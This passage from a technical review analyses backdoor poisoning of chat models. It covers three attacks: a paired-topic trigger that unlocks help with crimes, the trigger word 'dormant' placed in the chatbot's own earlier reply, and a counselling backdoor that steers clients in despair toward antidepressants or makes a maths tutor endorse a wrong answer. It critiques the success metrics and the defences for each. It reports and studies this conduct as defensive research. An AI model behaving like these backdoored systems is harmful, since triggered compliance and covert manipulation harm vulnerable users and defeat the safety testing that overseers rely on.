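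Under the instructions, a reply could also be rated safe if it warned of legal or ethical risks, even if it gave full directions before the warning. This would make attack success look too low and refusal rates too high. Yang, Hao and Lin don't report how often people agreed with GPT-4's judgments.

The choice of payload also affects who sets off the backdoor. In Yan and colleagues' attack, an ordinary user who asks about a politician gets a biased answer. Here, the user has to ask how to commit a crime, so someone who only wants help with a bank account won't see the payload. If the payload were abusive replies, two innocent topics could expose ordinary users to it, but none of these experiments trained a model to do that.

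### Are larger models easier to backdoor?

In their 2024 preprint, Yang, Hao and Lin claim that larger models are more vulnerable to these attacks and predict that the problem will grow as chat models get larger. Their evidence comes from two models. With two harmful topics, the attack success rate was 76% on TinyLlama and 94% on Vicuna, the larger model, which they suggest memorised the pattern more easily.

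With 100 test conversations each, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 67% to 83% for TinyLlama and 88% to 97% for Vicuna, so that gap probably isn't due to which conversations happened to be tested. With banking and robbery, the scores were 86% and 93%, and that difference could easily be chance. The intervals don't include variation between training runs, which the paper doesn't report.

The two models differ in developer and batch size as well as in number of parameters. Yang, Hao and Lin trained TinyLlama in batches of 256 examples and Vicuna in batches of 128, so four passes through 24,000 conversations gave TinyLlama about 375 updates and Vicuna about 750. Souly and colleagues found signs that the number of separate updates on poisoned data matters, so TinyLlama may have scored lower partly because it had half as many updates.

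Llama-3.1 doesn't fit the trend either. It is slightly larger than Vicuna but scored lower in both settings, although it was also trained with a lower learning rate. The published version still mentions the effect of size in its limitations, but now says only that the harm "may" grow with scale.

Yan and colleagues had tested model size more widely with a single topic, with mixed results. In related models trained in the same way, negative replies about Biden rose from 33% at 7 billion parameters to 40.5% at 65 billion. But when the payload was a harmless line of code added to programming answers, a model with 13 billion parameters was less affected than one with 7 billion. Yan and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at ignoring an addition unrelated to the question.

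### After a user's own safety fine-tuning

Many companies download a chat model and fine-tune it for their own purposes. Yang, Hao and Lin simulated a company that does this without knowing about the backdoor. They trained each backdoored model for four more passes on 10,000 new helpful chats and 10,000 new refusals. (Safety training by a model's original developer can be more extensive.)

Attack success fell but remained high:

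| Topics | TinyLlama | Vicuna | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two harmful | 76% → 65% | 94% → 72% | 89% → 63% |
| Harmless then harmful | 86% → 69% | 93% → 71% | 90% → 60% |

A backdoor triggered by a single topic was much easier to remove. Yang, Hao and Lin trained another TinyLlama to answer dangerous questions about robbery. The attack success rate started at 78% and fell to 10% after the same kind of safety fine-tuning, close to the clean model's 4%.

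They offer two explanations for why the paired-topic trigger survives the company's training. One is that the attacker has already trained the model on similar helpful chats and refusals, so it already predicts the company's data well and changes little when trained on it. When the model gives the next token in the data a probability $p$, training pushes that token's score up with a strength of $1-p$, which is 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.05 at 0.95.

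The other explanation is that the company's data is unlikely to contain both topics in one conversation. The single-topic result favours this explanation. An attacker can include general refusals with a single-topic backdoor too, but the company's refusals of robbery questions contradict that backdoor directly. The model gives those refusals a low probability, so training on them causes large updates. They don't contradict the paired backdoor, because the near-miss examples have already taught the model to refuse robbery questions that come up alone. The near-miss examples therefore help the backdoor survive and also make it more specific.

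If this is right, training on refusals in conversations with both topics should weaken the backdoor, much as clean examples about Biden weakened Yan and colleagues' attack. A company wouldn't know which pair to cover, though, and 50 topics make 2,450 ordered pairs. It might not need to cover them all, since a model could learn from fewer pairs to refuse dangerous questions whatever came earlier. Yang, Hao and Lin recommend covering many harmful topics but didn't test refusals that follow a variety of earlier topics.

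They did test larger amounts of ordinary data, using TinyLlama and two harmful topics. They kept the 2,000 poisoned and 2,000 single-topic conversations and separately varied the attacker's other data and the company's data from 10,000 to 40,000 conversations, producing 16 fine-tuned models. Attack success was lower with more company data and higher with more clean data from the attacker, but it stayed above 50% even with the least attacker data and the most company data. The added clean data reduced the poisoned share of the attacker's dataset from about 14% to 4.5%, so a lower poisoning rate went with a more persistent backdoor.

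In the main test, the company's data came from the same collections as the attacker's, which makes it easier for the backdoor to survive fine-tuning. With 20,000 conversations from a different collection, attack success on TinyLlama fell to 59% instead of 65% for two harmful topics, and to 55% instead of 69% for banking and robbery. For banking and robbery, this nearly doubled the loss from fine-tuning, from 17 points to 31, though Yang, Hao and Lin describe the drop in attack success as small.

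Other backdoors have faded faster. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that representative attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of clean fine-tuning, while the paired topics lost 14% to 33% in one round. The tasks and the number of rounds differ, so the comparison is rough. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) concludes that survival depends partly on how the attacker trained the backdoor.

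### An outside test of the released model

Yang, Hao and Lin released their Vicuna model with the banking and robbery backdoor, and Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) used it to compare defences in *CleanGen*. Without any defence, they measured an attack success rate of 65%, far below the original 93%. The change of judge probably accounts for some of the gap, since they used GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4, with almost the same instructions. The counting rules can't explain it, because Li and colleagues counted every harmful second answer, whatever the first reply was like, and the original study's stricter rule should have given the lower rate.

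Their version of clean fine-tuning used 2,000 examples, only 200 of them about safety. Attack success afterwards was 76%, higher than with no defence. Storing the model's parameters with less precision raised it to 86%. It is hard to see why either change would strengthen a backdoor, so differences of 10 or 20 points in these measurements should be read with caution. The result still agrees with the original study's finding that a little clean fine-tuning doesn't remove the backdoor.

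Pruning, which removes parameters that seem unimportant, cut the attack's success rate to 21%, and pruning followed by fine-tuning cut it to 2%. But the combined method also lowered the model's score on a standard ten-point helpfulness test from 6.31 to 4.70, a large loss for a chatbot's owner.

CleanGen itself also reached 2%, with a helpfulness score of 6.30. It leaves the backdoored model unchanged and compares its choice of each token with that of a second, weaker model, called the reference model:

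$$s_t=\frac{P(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{P_{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

Here $P$ and $P_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the backdoored model and the reference model assign to a token. If $P/P_{\text{ref}}$ is 20 or more, CleanGen replaces the token with the reference model's choice. Suppose the backdoored model begins a harmful answer with a token to which it assigns a probability of 0.8. If the reference model assigns that token 0.02, the ratio is 40 and CleanGen replaces it, perhaps with the start of a refusal. If the reference model assigns it 0.1, the ratio is 8 and the token stays.

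Since no probability can exceed 1, CleanGen never replaces a token to which the reference model assigns a probability above 0.05. It works against harmful compliance when the reference model would refuse, but it could miss a payload made of words that are likely under an ordinary model. The reference model can have its own backdoor, as long as a different attacker planted it.

Later results were less encouraging. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested CleanGen against five backdoor attacks on four newer models and found that it cut average attack success only from 74.6% to 49.0%. With CleanGen, attack success was 14.7% on one model but 65.5% on Llama-3.1. They write that nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor effectively once a model has learned it, and they recommend treating the training data before fine-tuning.

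## A trigger in the chatbot's own earlier reply

Zhang and colleagues found a way to put a trigger in a chatbot's replies, which an attacker can't write directly. A user first asks a harmless question whose natural answer contains the trigger word. After the chatbot answers, the user makes a dangerous request, and the chatbot complies even though the user never typed the word.

### Why a chatbot reads its own words

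Each request to a language model is independent, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state*, so the chat software has to send the model's previous reply back along with the user's next message. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that the software joins all the messages into one sequence of tokens, usually with markers for who wrote what, and the model continues that sequence.

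Let $s$ be the system prompt, $u_1$ and $u_2$ the user's two messages, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ the replies. The model generates the replies in two steps:

$$a_1\sim M_\theta(\cdot\mid s,u_1),\qquad a_2\sim M_\theta(\cdot\mid s,u_1,a_1,u_2)$$

The model produces the first reply in the first step and receives it as part of its input in the second. This can't happen with a text classifier, because the label it gives one text doesn't become part of the next. A model that answers isolated questions has no earlier reply in its input either, but its input does include the beginning of the reply it is writing. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this with altered weights and hardware instead of poisoned data.

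The earlier reply can be made up. Developers who use Claude through its programming interface send the whole conversation each time, and Anthropic's *Messages examples* notes that they can include assistant messages Claude never wrote. Someone with this kind of access to a backdoored model could write the trigger into an invented reply. A person using an ordinary chat window usually can't, and has to get the chatbot to say the trigger.

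### A word that is rare but easy to elicit

The main trigger was "dormant". Zhang and colleagues wanted a word that seldom comes up by accident but that a chatbot will readily use when asked the right question. They found "dormant" in 0.02% to 0.19% of rounds (a user's message and the reply) across three collections of chatbot conversations. A much rarer word would have required odd questions to elicit. "Dormant" can also describe volcanoes, bank accounts and living things, while "penguin" would have tied the attack to one subject.

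The highest of those frequencies, 0.19%, comes from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. If rounds were independent, the word would appear by chance in about 2% of ten-round conversations. Most of those users would notice nothing, because this payload also requires a dangerous request. If the payload were abuse, a chatbot could insult a user right after an ordinary answer, such as an explanation of a volcano. Zhang and colleagues didn't test that case.

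### Matched training pairs

Each poisoned conversation in the training data has a matching clean version. In both, the user starts with the same harmless question and finishes with the same dangerous request. The chatbot's first answer contains the trigger word only in the poisoned version, and the two answers otherwise differ as little as possible. The chatbot then complies with the dangerous request in the poisoned version and refuses it in the clean one.

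The user's messages are identical in both versions of a conversation, so they can't help the model predict the ending. At a poisoning rate of 5%, each training set had 50 conversations that ended in compliance, 50 matching versions that did not, and 900 ordinary chats. The model can predict all 100 paired endings correctly if it uses the trigger word in the chatbot's first answer, but if it ignores that answer, it has at best a 50% chance of guessing each one.

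Zhang and colleagues also made the harmless training questions broad, so that their topics weren't tied to the trigger word. Otherwise the model might have learned to comply after any question about volcanoes.

However, the pairs don't teach the model that the word has to be in its own reply. The training questions never contain "dormant", so the rule "comply if the word appeared anywhere earlier" fits the pairs just as well. To tell the two rules apart, researchers would need conversations in which only the user says the word. The study reports no such test, so it shows that a word in the chatbot's reply is enough to activate the backdoor, but not that the same word from a user would fail to activate it.

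### How often the attack worked

The experiment covered Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, each with 7 billion parameters, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Training made 14 passes through the data, so at the 5% rate each model was trained on its 50 poisoned conversations 14 times. Souly and colleagues used a single pass, which makes their counts hard to compare with these.

During testing, each model wrote its own first answer, and the trigger word didn't always appear. The table's first four columns of figures are the published percentages, and the last column is the appearance rate multiplied by the success rate.

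| Model and poisoning rate | Word appeared | Complied, word present | Refused, word absent | Refused after an ordinary first exchange | Estimated success over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 5% | 60.0 | 93.75 | 88.89 | 98 | 56 |
| Llama 2, 10% | 57.0 | 95.00 | 100.00 | 96 | 54 |
| Llama 2, 20% | 65.0 | 98.55 | 96.77 | 97 | 64 |
| Mistral, 5% | 50.5 | 100.00 | 96.08 | 100 | 51 |
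| Mistral, 10% | 41.0 | 100.00 | 96.55 | 98 | 41 |
| Mistral, 20% | 48.5 | 100.00 | 95.74 | 97 | 49 |
| Gemma, 5% | 22.0 | 100.00 | 82.67 | 99 | 22 |
| Gemma, 10% | 34.0 | 100.00 | 93.85 | 99 | 34 |
| Gemma, 20% | 40.5 | 100.00 | 91.07 | 98 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 5% | 36.5 | 83.78 | 100.00 | 100 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 10% | 44.5 | 95.83 | 96.15 | 98 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 20% | 53.5 | 88.46 | 100.00 | 99 | 47 |

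Once the word had appeared, the models complied at least 84% of the time, even at the lowest poisoning rate, and raising that rate made little consistent difference. Two other trigger words, "innate" and "recessive", also worked, with success rates between 73% and 100%. The models were somewhat less selective with these words, and the refusal rate after an ordinary first exchange fell as low as 87%.

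A rule-based method scored the replies to dangerous requests. Such methods often search for typical refusal phrases. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that this search doesn't check whether a reply is coherent or harmful. Some replies counted as successes may therefore have agreed to help without giving any real help.

### Success per attempt

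Because the published success rate covers only conversations in which the word appeared, we have to multiply it by the appearance rate to estimate how often a whole attempt worked:

$$\text{overall success}\approx\text{appearance rate}\times\text{success rate when the word appeared}$$

For Llama 2 at 5%, the overall rate is 0.60 × 0.9375, or about 56% of attempts. Gemma's published success rate at 5% is 100%, but the word appeared only 22% of the time, so the attack worked in about 22% of attempts. Gemma looks more vulnerable than Llama 2 by the published rate but much less vulnerable by the overall rate.

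Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates are between different quantities. Comparing Llama 2's 93.75% with the 94% that Yang, Hao and Lin measured for Vicuna would have this problem, because only the Vicuna figure counts every test conversation.

Zhang and colleagues defend the narrower rate. They used a mixture of better and worse questions in the main test because they also needed conversations without the word to measure refusals. In a separate test, they picked five good questions and asked each 40 times. Every model used the word every time, at every poisoning rate. They therefore treat the success rate in the table as the rate a real attacker would achieve from start to finish.

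This is reasonable for an attacker who can try out questions in advance. But the separate test measured only whether the word appeared and didn't include the dangerous request, so the combined rate for those five questions is an assumption. For users who don't know about the backdoor, the relevant rate is how often the word comes up in normal conversation, and it rarely does.

### Compliance without the word

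Each test group had 100 two-turn conversations. Gemma's refusal rate of 82.67% at 5% matches 62 refusals in the 75 conversations without the trigger word, so the word was present in the other 25. (The published appearance rate of 22% is slightly lower, apparently because it includes a second group, in which the follow-up request was harmless.) Gemma complied in all 25 conversations with the word and in 13 of the 75 without it, so about a third of its dangerous answers came without the trigger.

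The false activation rate in those 75 conversations is 17%, compared with 1% after an ordinary first exchange. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The 75 conversations began with questions designed to elicit "dormant", so Gemma may have answered with a related word such as "inactive", and the backdoor may have reacted to the meaning or the subject. If so, these conversations were accidental near misses and a harder test than the ordinary exchanges. The other models misfired less in this test. Llama 2 had a rate of 5%, and the next worst model after Gemma had a rate of 11%.

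The perfect success rate for Gemma also rests on only 25 conversations, which is compatible with a true rate as low as about 86%.

A further test paired the trigger word with harmless follow-up requests, and 97% to 100% of the conversations counted as normal. The judge, GPT-4o, checked only for harmful content and had instructions to ignore quality and relevance, so a useless answer or a refusal of a harmless request would also have counted as normal.

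### A weaker refusal signal

Zhang and colleagues also looked inside Llama 2 to see what the word changed. They used a method from Arditi and colleagues, who compare a model's internal activity on dangerous and harmless requests. At a given layer, this activity is a long list of numbers, $h$. Averaging it over each kind of request and subtracting gives a *refusal direction*:

$$r=\bar h_{\text{dangerous}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}},\qquad \text{refusal signal}=\frac{h\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

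Suppose the activity consisted of two numbers, with averages of (4, 5) for dangerous requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. A new request that produces (5, 5) has a signal of (15 + 20)/5 = 7, and one with (5, 4) has a signal of 6.2. A higher signal usually goes with a stronger tendency to refuse.

The researchers computed the direction from 128 requests of each kind. They then built 100 pairs of conversations. The two conversations in each pair ended in the same dangerous request and differed in one word of the chatbot's earlier reply, which was the trigger "dormant" in one version and a neutral word such as "serene" in the other. At the last layer, the signal was lower with the trigger in 95 of the 100 pairs, and its average fell from 71.04 to 67.89.

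The consistency is strong evidence that the word affects how the model processes the request, but weaker evidence about why the model complies. The average drop is only about 4% of the signal, and without knowing the typical signal for a harmless request, we can't tell whether that is enough to turn a refusal into compliance. Without a comparison with an unpoisoned Llama 2, we also can't tell how much of the drop comes merely from replacing one word with another. The study didn't restore the signal in triggered conversations to see whether the refusals came back.

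Later work makes the measurement harder to interpret. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, found groups of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) computed a direction in the same way for a newer Gemma model and added it to the model's activity while it was refusing to reveal its instructions. The model kept refusing, but its use of words about harm and danger rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. A change along this direction can therefore alter how a refusal is worded without altering whether the model refuses.

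### What a defender has to check

Defences that inspect or reword the user's messages did little against this attack, because the trigger is in the chatbot's earlier reply. The user's message still contains the dangerous request, so a filter that blocks such requests could stop the attack even if the backdoor is unknown, but the study didn't test one. Such a filter would also block many requests that the chatbot would have refused anyway. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), more than half of the interactions that fine-tuned classifiers blocked based on the request alone were safe.

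Checking the reply as well addresses this, and some replies make sense only in context. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a classifier that judges each part of a reply together with the conversation before it, which helps it catch answers that look harmless in isolation. The classifier could notice that the chatbot was answering a dangerous request without recognising "dormant" as a trigger.

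Finding the backdoor requires examining the chatbot's replies. Searching only the users' messages in the training data can't distinguish a poisoned conversation from its matched refusal. Testing the finished model can also miss the backdoor. With "dormant" as the trigger, the model refused dangerous questions after ordinary small talk at least 96% of the time, so it would probably pass a standard safety test. A tester could repeat a dangerous request with the chatbot's earlier replies removed or reworded and see whether the answer changes. Zhang and colleagues didn't try this, and they tested only conversations in which the trigger came immediately before the request, so it is unclear how far back a tester would have to look.

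Some triggers don't depend on particular words from either the user or the chatbot. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* uses the number of turns alone, and plants the backdoor by altering the training code instead of poisoning the stored data. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses poisoned data to tie payloads to the length of the input, a condition that an ordinary conversation can meet just by going on long enough. Safety tests that stop after a few short exchanges would miss both triggers.

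## Counselling chatbots whose advice turns harmful over many turns

Most of the experiments so far counted an attack as successful once the payload appeared in a reply. But a person talking to a counselling chatbot will usually respond, and may object. In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, Zhiyang Xia, Yuming Shang and Xi Zhang tested whether a backdoor can keep steering the conversation after the client responds. Their payload is a polite push towards medication. It isn't abusive, and unlike harmful compliance, it doesn't fulfil a dangerous request from the client.

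The targets are *proactive dialogue systems*. Deng, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Proactive Dialogue Systems*, say these can lead a conversation towards a goal of their own, whereas an ordinary chatbot mostly answers what it is asked. For example, a tutoring chatbot leads a student towards a solution and tries another explanation if the first one fails. An attacker who changes the goal can exploit this ability to adapt to what the user says.

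### Two contributors who play client and counsellor

A counselling chatbot learns to imitate only the counsellor's messages, so an attacker couldn't poison it by typing the payload as a user, as in Weeks and colleagues' attack. Xia, Shang and Zhang therefore assume that two contributors to a dialogue dataset collude, one playing the client and the other the counsellor. Together they write both the trigger and the reply to it, but they can't see the model, change anyone else's data or take part in later chats.

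This requires both people to qualify for their roles, get to talk to each other, and have enough of their conversations kept by the developer. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a real collection of this kind, ESConv, in which paid crowdworkers played a help-seeker and a supporter. Only 425 of 5,449 applicants passed the training for supporters. A program then approved conversations based on message length and the participants' ratings of each other, so colluders could give each other high ratings.

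Attackers would find it harder to hide how much they contributed. ESConv has 1,053 approved conversations, about 2.5 per supporter, and one of the backdoor tests added 137 poisoned conversations to this dataset. At the dataset's average of 22.6 minutes per chat, a single pair of contributors would need more than 50 hours to produce them.

The main experiments used two Chinese datasets. *PsyDT* (2024) describes the first as synthetic dialogues that imitate one professional counsellor's style. Most of the second, PsyDial, combines real counsellors' replies with client messages that a language model reconstructed, according to *AROMA* (2026). Xia, Shang and Zhang wrote their poisoned dialogues with GPT-4o and added them to the training data themselves, so their results show what happens once a developer has accepted such dialogues, but not how easily two people could get them accepted.

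### One reply, three replies or fifteen

The trigger is a short phrase expressing extreme despair, which the client uses once. The three versions of the attack differ in how long the steering lasts:

- In the *one-reply attack*, the chatbot immediately recommends a specific antidepressant.
- In the *three-reply attack*, it first comforts the client, then brings up treatment in general terms, and finally names a drug.
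- In the *open-ended attack*, it keeps guiding the client towards medication for 15 rounds, without having to name a drug.

A single phrase sets off the whole sequence. *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) describes a different design for AI agents, in which every harmful step needs its own trigger.

The longer attacks are harder because each answer from the client changes the context for the next reply. Suppose the clients in all the poisoned training dialogues accept the suggestion of medication. A real client then types the trigger, reads the suggestion and says she doesn't want pills. The conversation still contains the trigger, but it now looks less like the poisoned dialogues and more like ordinary ones, in which a counsellor accepts the refusal and asks about it. The model may then do the same. It may also return to ordinary replies if the client changes the subject.

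For the open-ended attack, Xia, Shang and Zhang therefore trained the chatbot on conversations with simulated clients who don't always cooperate. One language-model role planned the direction of each reply, a second wrote the counsellor's words, and a third played the client. Each client had a randomly drawn style of eight traits, such as trust and attitude to suggestions, and the model playing the client wasn't given the attacker's goal. Some clients hesitated or refused, and the counsellor kept steering them, so the chatbot could learn to keep pushing after an objection.

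Removing the planner lowered the open-ended success rate from 87.1% to 67.7% in one setting. The researchers didn't train a comparison model on clients who always agreed, so it is unclear how much the varied clients contributed.

### How often the steering worked

Xia, Shang and Zhang fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, two open chat models, on each dataset. The table gives percentage success rates with 500 poisoned dialogues. The last column shows how often a clean model's replies to the same conversations met the open-ended criterion.

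| Dataset and model | One reply | Three replies | Open-ended | Open-ended, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsyDT, Llama3 | 84.3 | 66.4 | 87.1 | 59.7 |
| PsyDT, Qwen2 | 91.8 | 64.2 | 75.1 | 67.3 |
| PsyDial, Llama3 | 85.1 | 56.7 | 92.9 | 43.4 |
| PsyDial, Qwen2 | 82.1 | 64.2 | 77.2 | 58.3 |

The first three columns measure different things, so they can't show which attack is strongest. The one-reply attack counted as a success when two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both judged that the first reply after the trigger proposed a named antidepressant. Clean models never proposed one in the 134 test conversations. With only 100 poisoned dialogues, the success rate was between 8% and 19%.

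The three-reply attack had to succeed at every stage, with GPT-4o as the judge:

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_{i,1}\,z_{i,2}\,z_{i,3}$$

Here $N$ is the number of test conversations, and $z_{i,k}$ is 1 if conversation $i$ meets the criterion for stage $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. Failing any one stage makes the product zero. With 500 poisoned dialogues, the first stage succeeded 92% to 98% of the time. That stage only required the chatbot to comfort the client without proposing medication, which an ordinary counselling model would often do. Success at the later stages is better evidence of a backdoor, and most of the failures occurred there. The test also assumed that clients would roughly follow the planned conversation.

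### What the open-ended figures measure

The open-ended success rate is the share of replies that guided the client towards medication or recommended psychotherapy, a professional assessment or contact with a doctor. These can be good suggestions for someone in extreme despair. A rate of 87% may therefore include replies that were harmless or didn't mention medication.

The clean models show how much this matters. Xia, Shang and Zhang gave them the exact conversations that the poisoned models had produced with simulated clients, and asked for the next reply at each step. With 500 poisoned dialogues, 43% to 67% of the clean replies also met the criterion. (The paper's main results table lists the clean models' success rate as zero, which is hard to reconcile with this comparison.) The more useful measure is the gap at each step $t$:

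$$\Delta_t=R_{\text{poisoned}}(t)-R_{\text{clean}}(t)$$

where $R$ is the share of replies that meet the criterion. Averaged over all 15 steps, the gap ranged from 8 percentage points for Qwen2 on PsyDT to about 50 for Llama3 on PsyDial.

The gap between how often the poisoned and clean models recommended treatment usually shrank as the conversation went on. For Llama3 on PsyDT, it averaged 56 points over the first three replies and 5 over the last five. For Qwen2 on the same dataset, it fell from 40 points to −6, so the clean model ended up recommending treatment more often than the poisoned one. The poisoned models generally kept steering, but the clean models' rate rose, probably because any counselling model is likely to keep talking about treatment once the conversation is about treatment.

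This suggests that the backdoor has most of its effect early, by changing the subject of the conversation. The comparison may also understate the total effect, because the clean model was tested only on the poisoned model's conversations. Suppose a clean model would recommend treatment in 20% of its replies in its own conversations, but in 70% after ten rounds of talk about medication. A poisoned model with a rate of 75% would then be only 5 points higher on the same conversations, but 55 points higher than a clean model in its own conversations. Running both models separately from the trigger onwards would measure the total effect, but the study didn't do this.

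### Simulated clients and simulated judges

Language models played all the clients. On PsyDT, GPT-4o played the client and judged the poisoned model's open-ended replies, and GPT-4o-mini did both on PsyDial. GPT-4o had also helped write the poisoned data, so the simulated clients may have behaved more like the training examples than real people would. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) reports that synthetic counselling dialogues miss some of the dynamics of human ones.

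People checked a sample of the automatic judge's labels. For the open-ended attack, they agreed with 577 of 600, and 20 of the 23 disagreements were successful attacks that the judge had missed. GPT-4o-mini labelled all the clean models' replies, and people didn't check those labels. The gap on PsyDT therefore compares labels from two different judges, and part of it could come from one being stricter. This problem doesn't affect PsyDial, where the gaps were larger.

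Half of the attitudes that simulated clients could have towards suggestions were defensive or openly rejecting. With 500 poisoned dialogues, the gap for these clients ranged from 4 to 53 points. The lowest gap, for Qwen2 on PsyDT, combines a gap of 11 points for clients who rejected suggestions outright with one of −5 for defensive clients. Neither of these two figures is precise, because the groups had only 30 and 28 conversations.

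The effect of changing the subject is untested, because the simulated client had instructions to respond to the chatbot's last message and not to start an unrelated topic. If a real client suddenly began talking about her job, the chatbot might return to normal, or the steering might resume later.

### Poisoning rate, normal quality and misfires

The paper gives poisoning rates in rounds:

$$\text{turn-level poisoning rate}=\frac{\text{targeted replies in the poisoned dialogues}}{\text{rounds in the clean dialogues}}$$

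PsyDT has 86,054 rounds in 4,759 dialogues. Adding 500 poisoned dialogues gives a poisoning rate, measured in rounds, of 0.58% for the one-reply attack, 1.74% for the three-reply attack and 8.7% for the open-ended attack. In all three cases, the poisoned dialogues make up about 9.5% of the dialogues in the final training set. For PsyDial, which has fewer but longer dialogues, the share is about 17%.

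In normal conversations, the poisoned models replied almost as well as the clean ones. Two language models rated the replies from 0 to 3 for emotional empathy, understanding, conversation strategy and professional attitude. With 500 poisoned dialogues, the open-ended attack lowered the average rating by 0.02 to 0.12 points. An owner relying on these ratings would probably not notice the backdoor. The ratings are a rough guide at best, since even the clean models averaged only 1.23 on PsyDial.

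The false activation rate was below 0.5% for the one-reply attack, almost zero for the three-reply attack, and between 1.39% and 2.26% for the open-ended attack with 500 poisoned dialogues. The very small figures for the other attacks suggest that these are rates per reply. PsyDial dialogues average about 40 rounds. If the rate is 2.26% per reply and false activations are independent, about 60% of conversations that long would contain at least one.

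The study doesn't report how the chatbots responded to other expressions of despair. The researchers tried two other trigger phrases, but they trained a new model for each. Of all the phrases similar to the trigger, other expressions of despair matter most for a counselling service, because distressed clients will use many of them.

### English counselling and maths tutoring

The attacks also worked in English. With 137 poisoned dialogues added to ESConv, the success rates on Llama3 were 95.5% for one reply, 61.2% for three and 91.6% for the open-ended attack. The 91.6% figure has the same problem as the Chinese results, which is that the success criterion also covers good advice.

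A test on maths tutoring avoids that problem. Xia, Shang and Zhang used MathDial, a collection of tutoring conversations in which a student has solved a problem incorrectly. They added 60 poisoned dialogues to 2,262 clean ones and trained Llama3 to endorse the student's wrong solution after an expression of despair. Endorsing a known mistake is clearly bad tutoring, so an ordinary tutor is unlikely to do it.

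On 76 new problems, the one-reply and three-reply attacks both succeeded 98.7% of the time. In the open-ended attack, which lasted five replies here, the tutor endorsed the mistake in 59.2% of replies with the trigger and 0.79% without it. The success rate is lower than in counselling, but this result is the clearest evidence that a backdoor can steer an open conversation. GPT-4o-mini played the student and was instructed to keep the mistaken belief, so the test doesn't show whether a student with doubts could have got the tutor to admit the error.

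### Filters and later training

Developers could try to remove the poisoned dialogues before training. Two word-list filters, from the Data-Juicer and ChineseWebText 2.0 projects, caught none of them. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier that reads each reply together with the conversation before it, rejected 0.6% of the dialogues for the one-reply attack and 0.4% for each of the longer attacks. The researchers had to reconstruct the one-reply dialogues for this test, so the 0.6% figure doesn't come from the original training data.

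These tools look for openly harmful content, such as toxic replies, and the poisoned dialogues contain very little of it. A filter designed for counselling might do better. For example, a developer could search the counsellors' replies for drug names, which the researchers deliberately didn't add to the word lists. This should find most of the dialogues for the one-reply and three-reply attacks, since both end with a named drug. It wouldn't catch the open-ended dialogues, whose writers had instructions to avoid specific drugs, doses and diagnoses.

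The researchers also tested three defences on a model that had already learned the backdoor. Llama Guard blocks replies it classifies as unsafe. DPO trains the model directly on pairs of safer and less safe answers. The third method trains a separate model to score safety and uses reinforcement learning to raise the chatbot's scores. The table gives the remaining success rates for Llama3 on PsyDT, in percent.

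| Defence | One reply | Three replies | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 66.4 | 87.1 |
| Llama Guard | 56.7 | 50.0 | 85.7 |
| DPO | 85.1 | 66.4 | 83.0 |
| Safety scores and reinforcement learning | 50.8 | 49.3 | 77.0 |

About 60% of a clean model's replies in the same conversations also met the criterion, so the open-ended figures should be compared with that rate, not with zero. Reinforcement learning removed roughly a third of the excess above that baseline, although a defended model would also produce different conversations.

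The test put the defences at a disadvantage. Both training methods used general safety examples in English, while the counselling was in Chinese. Llama Guard received only the client's latest message and the reply, and when it blocked a reply, the conversation continued as if the reply had appeared. Safety training on counselling dialogues in which clients express despair might work much better.

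### Checking a whole conversation

A suggestion to see a doctor may be harmless the first time and coercive the tenth time, after the client has said no. A check that scores each reply separately can't tell the two apart. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the general problem. Let $g(t_i)$ be the risk score of round $i$ by itself and $G(t_i\mid S_{1\ldots i-1})$ its score given all the earlier rounds. A conversation is harmful only as a whole if it breaks the policy and

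$$\max_i g(t_i)<\tau\quad\text{but}\quad\max_i G(t_i\mid S_{1\ldots i-1})\ge\theta$$

where $\tau$ and $\theta$ are the thresholds for raising an alarm. Their system tracks how far a conversation drifts from its original purpose, how much sensitive information it accumulates, and whether the chatbot refuses less often over time. These signals mostly suit a user who is trying to manipulate a chatbot. In the counselling attack, the chatbot does the manipulating and the client is the one who refuses. Drift could still be useful, but the other two would probably miss the problem.

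A check for this payload would need to look at what the chatbot does after an objection. One possible measure is

$$\text{push rate after refusal}=\frac{\text{later replies that return to the refused option}}{\text{all replies after the refusal}}$$

Suppose two chatbots each mention medication in four of 15 replies. One mentions it four times before the client refuses it and never again, while the other mentions it once before the refusal and three times after. Only the second has a push rate above zero, despite the identical overall rates. Xia, Shang and Zhang grouped their results by the client's general attitude, which doesn't show whether the mentions came before or after a refusal.

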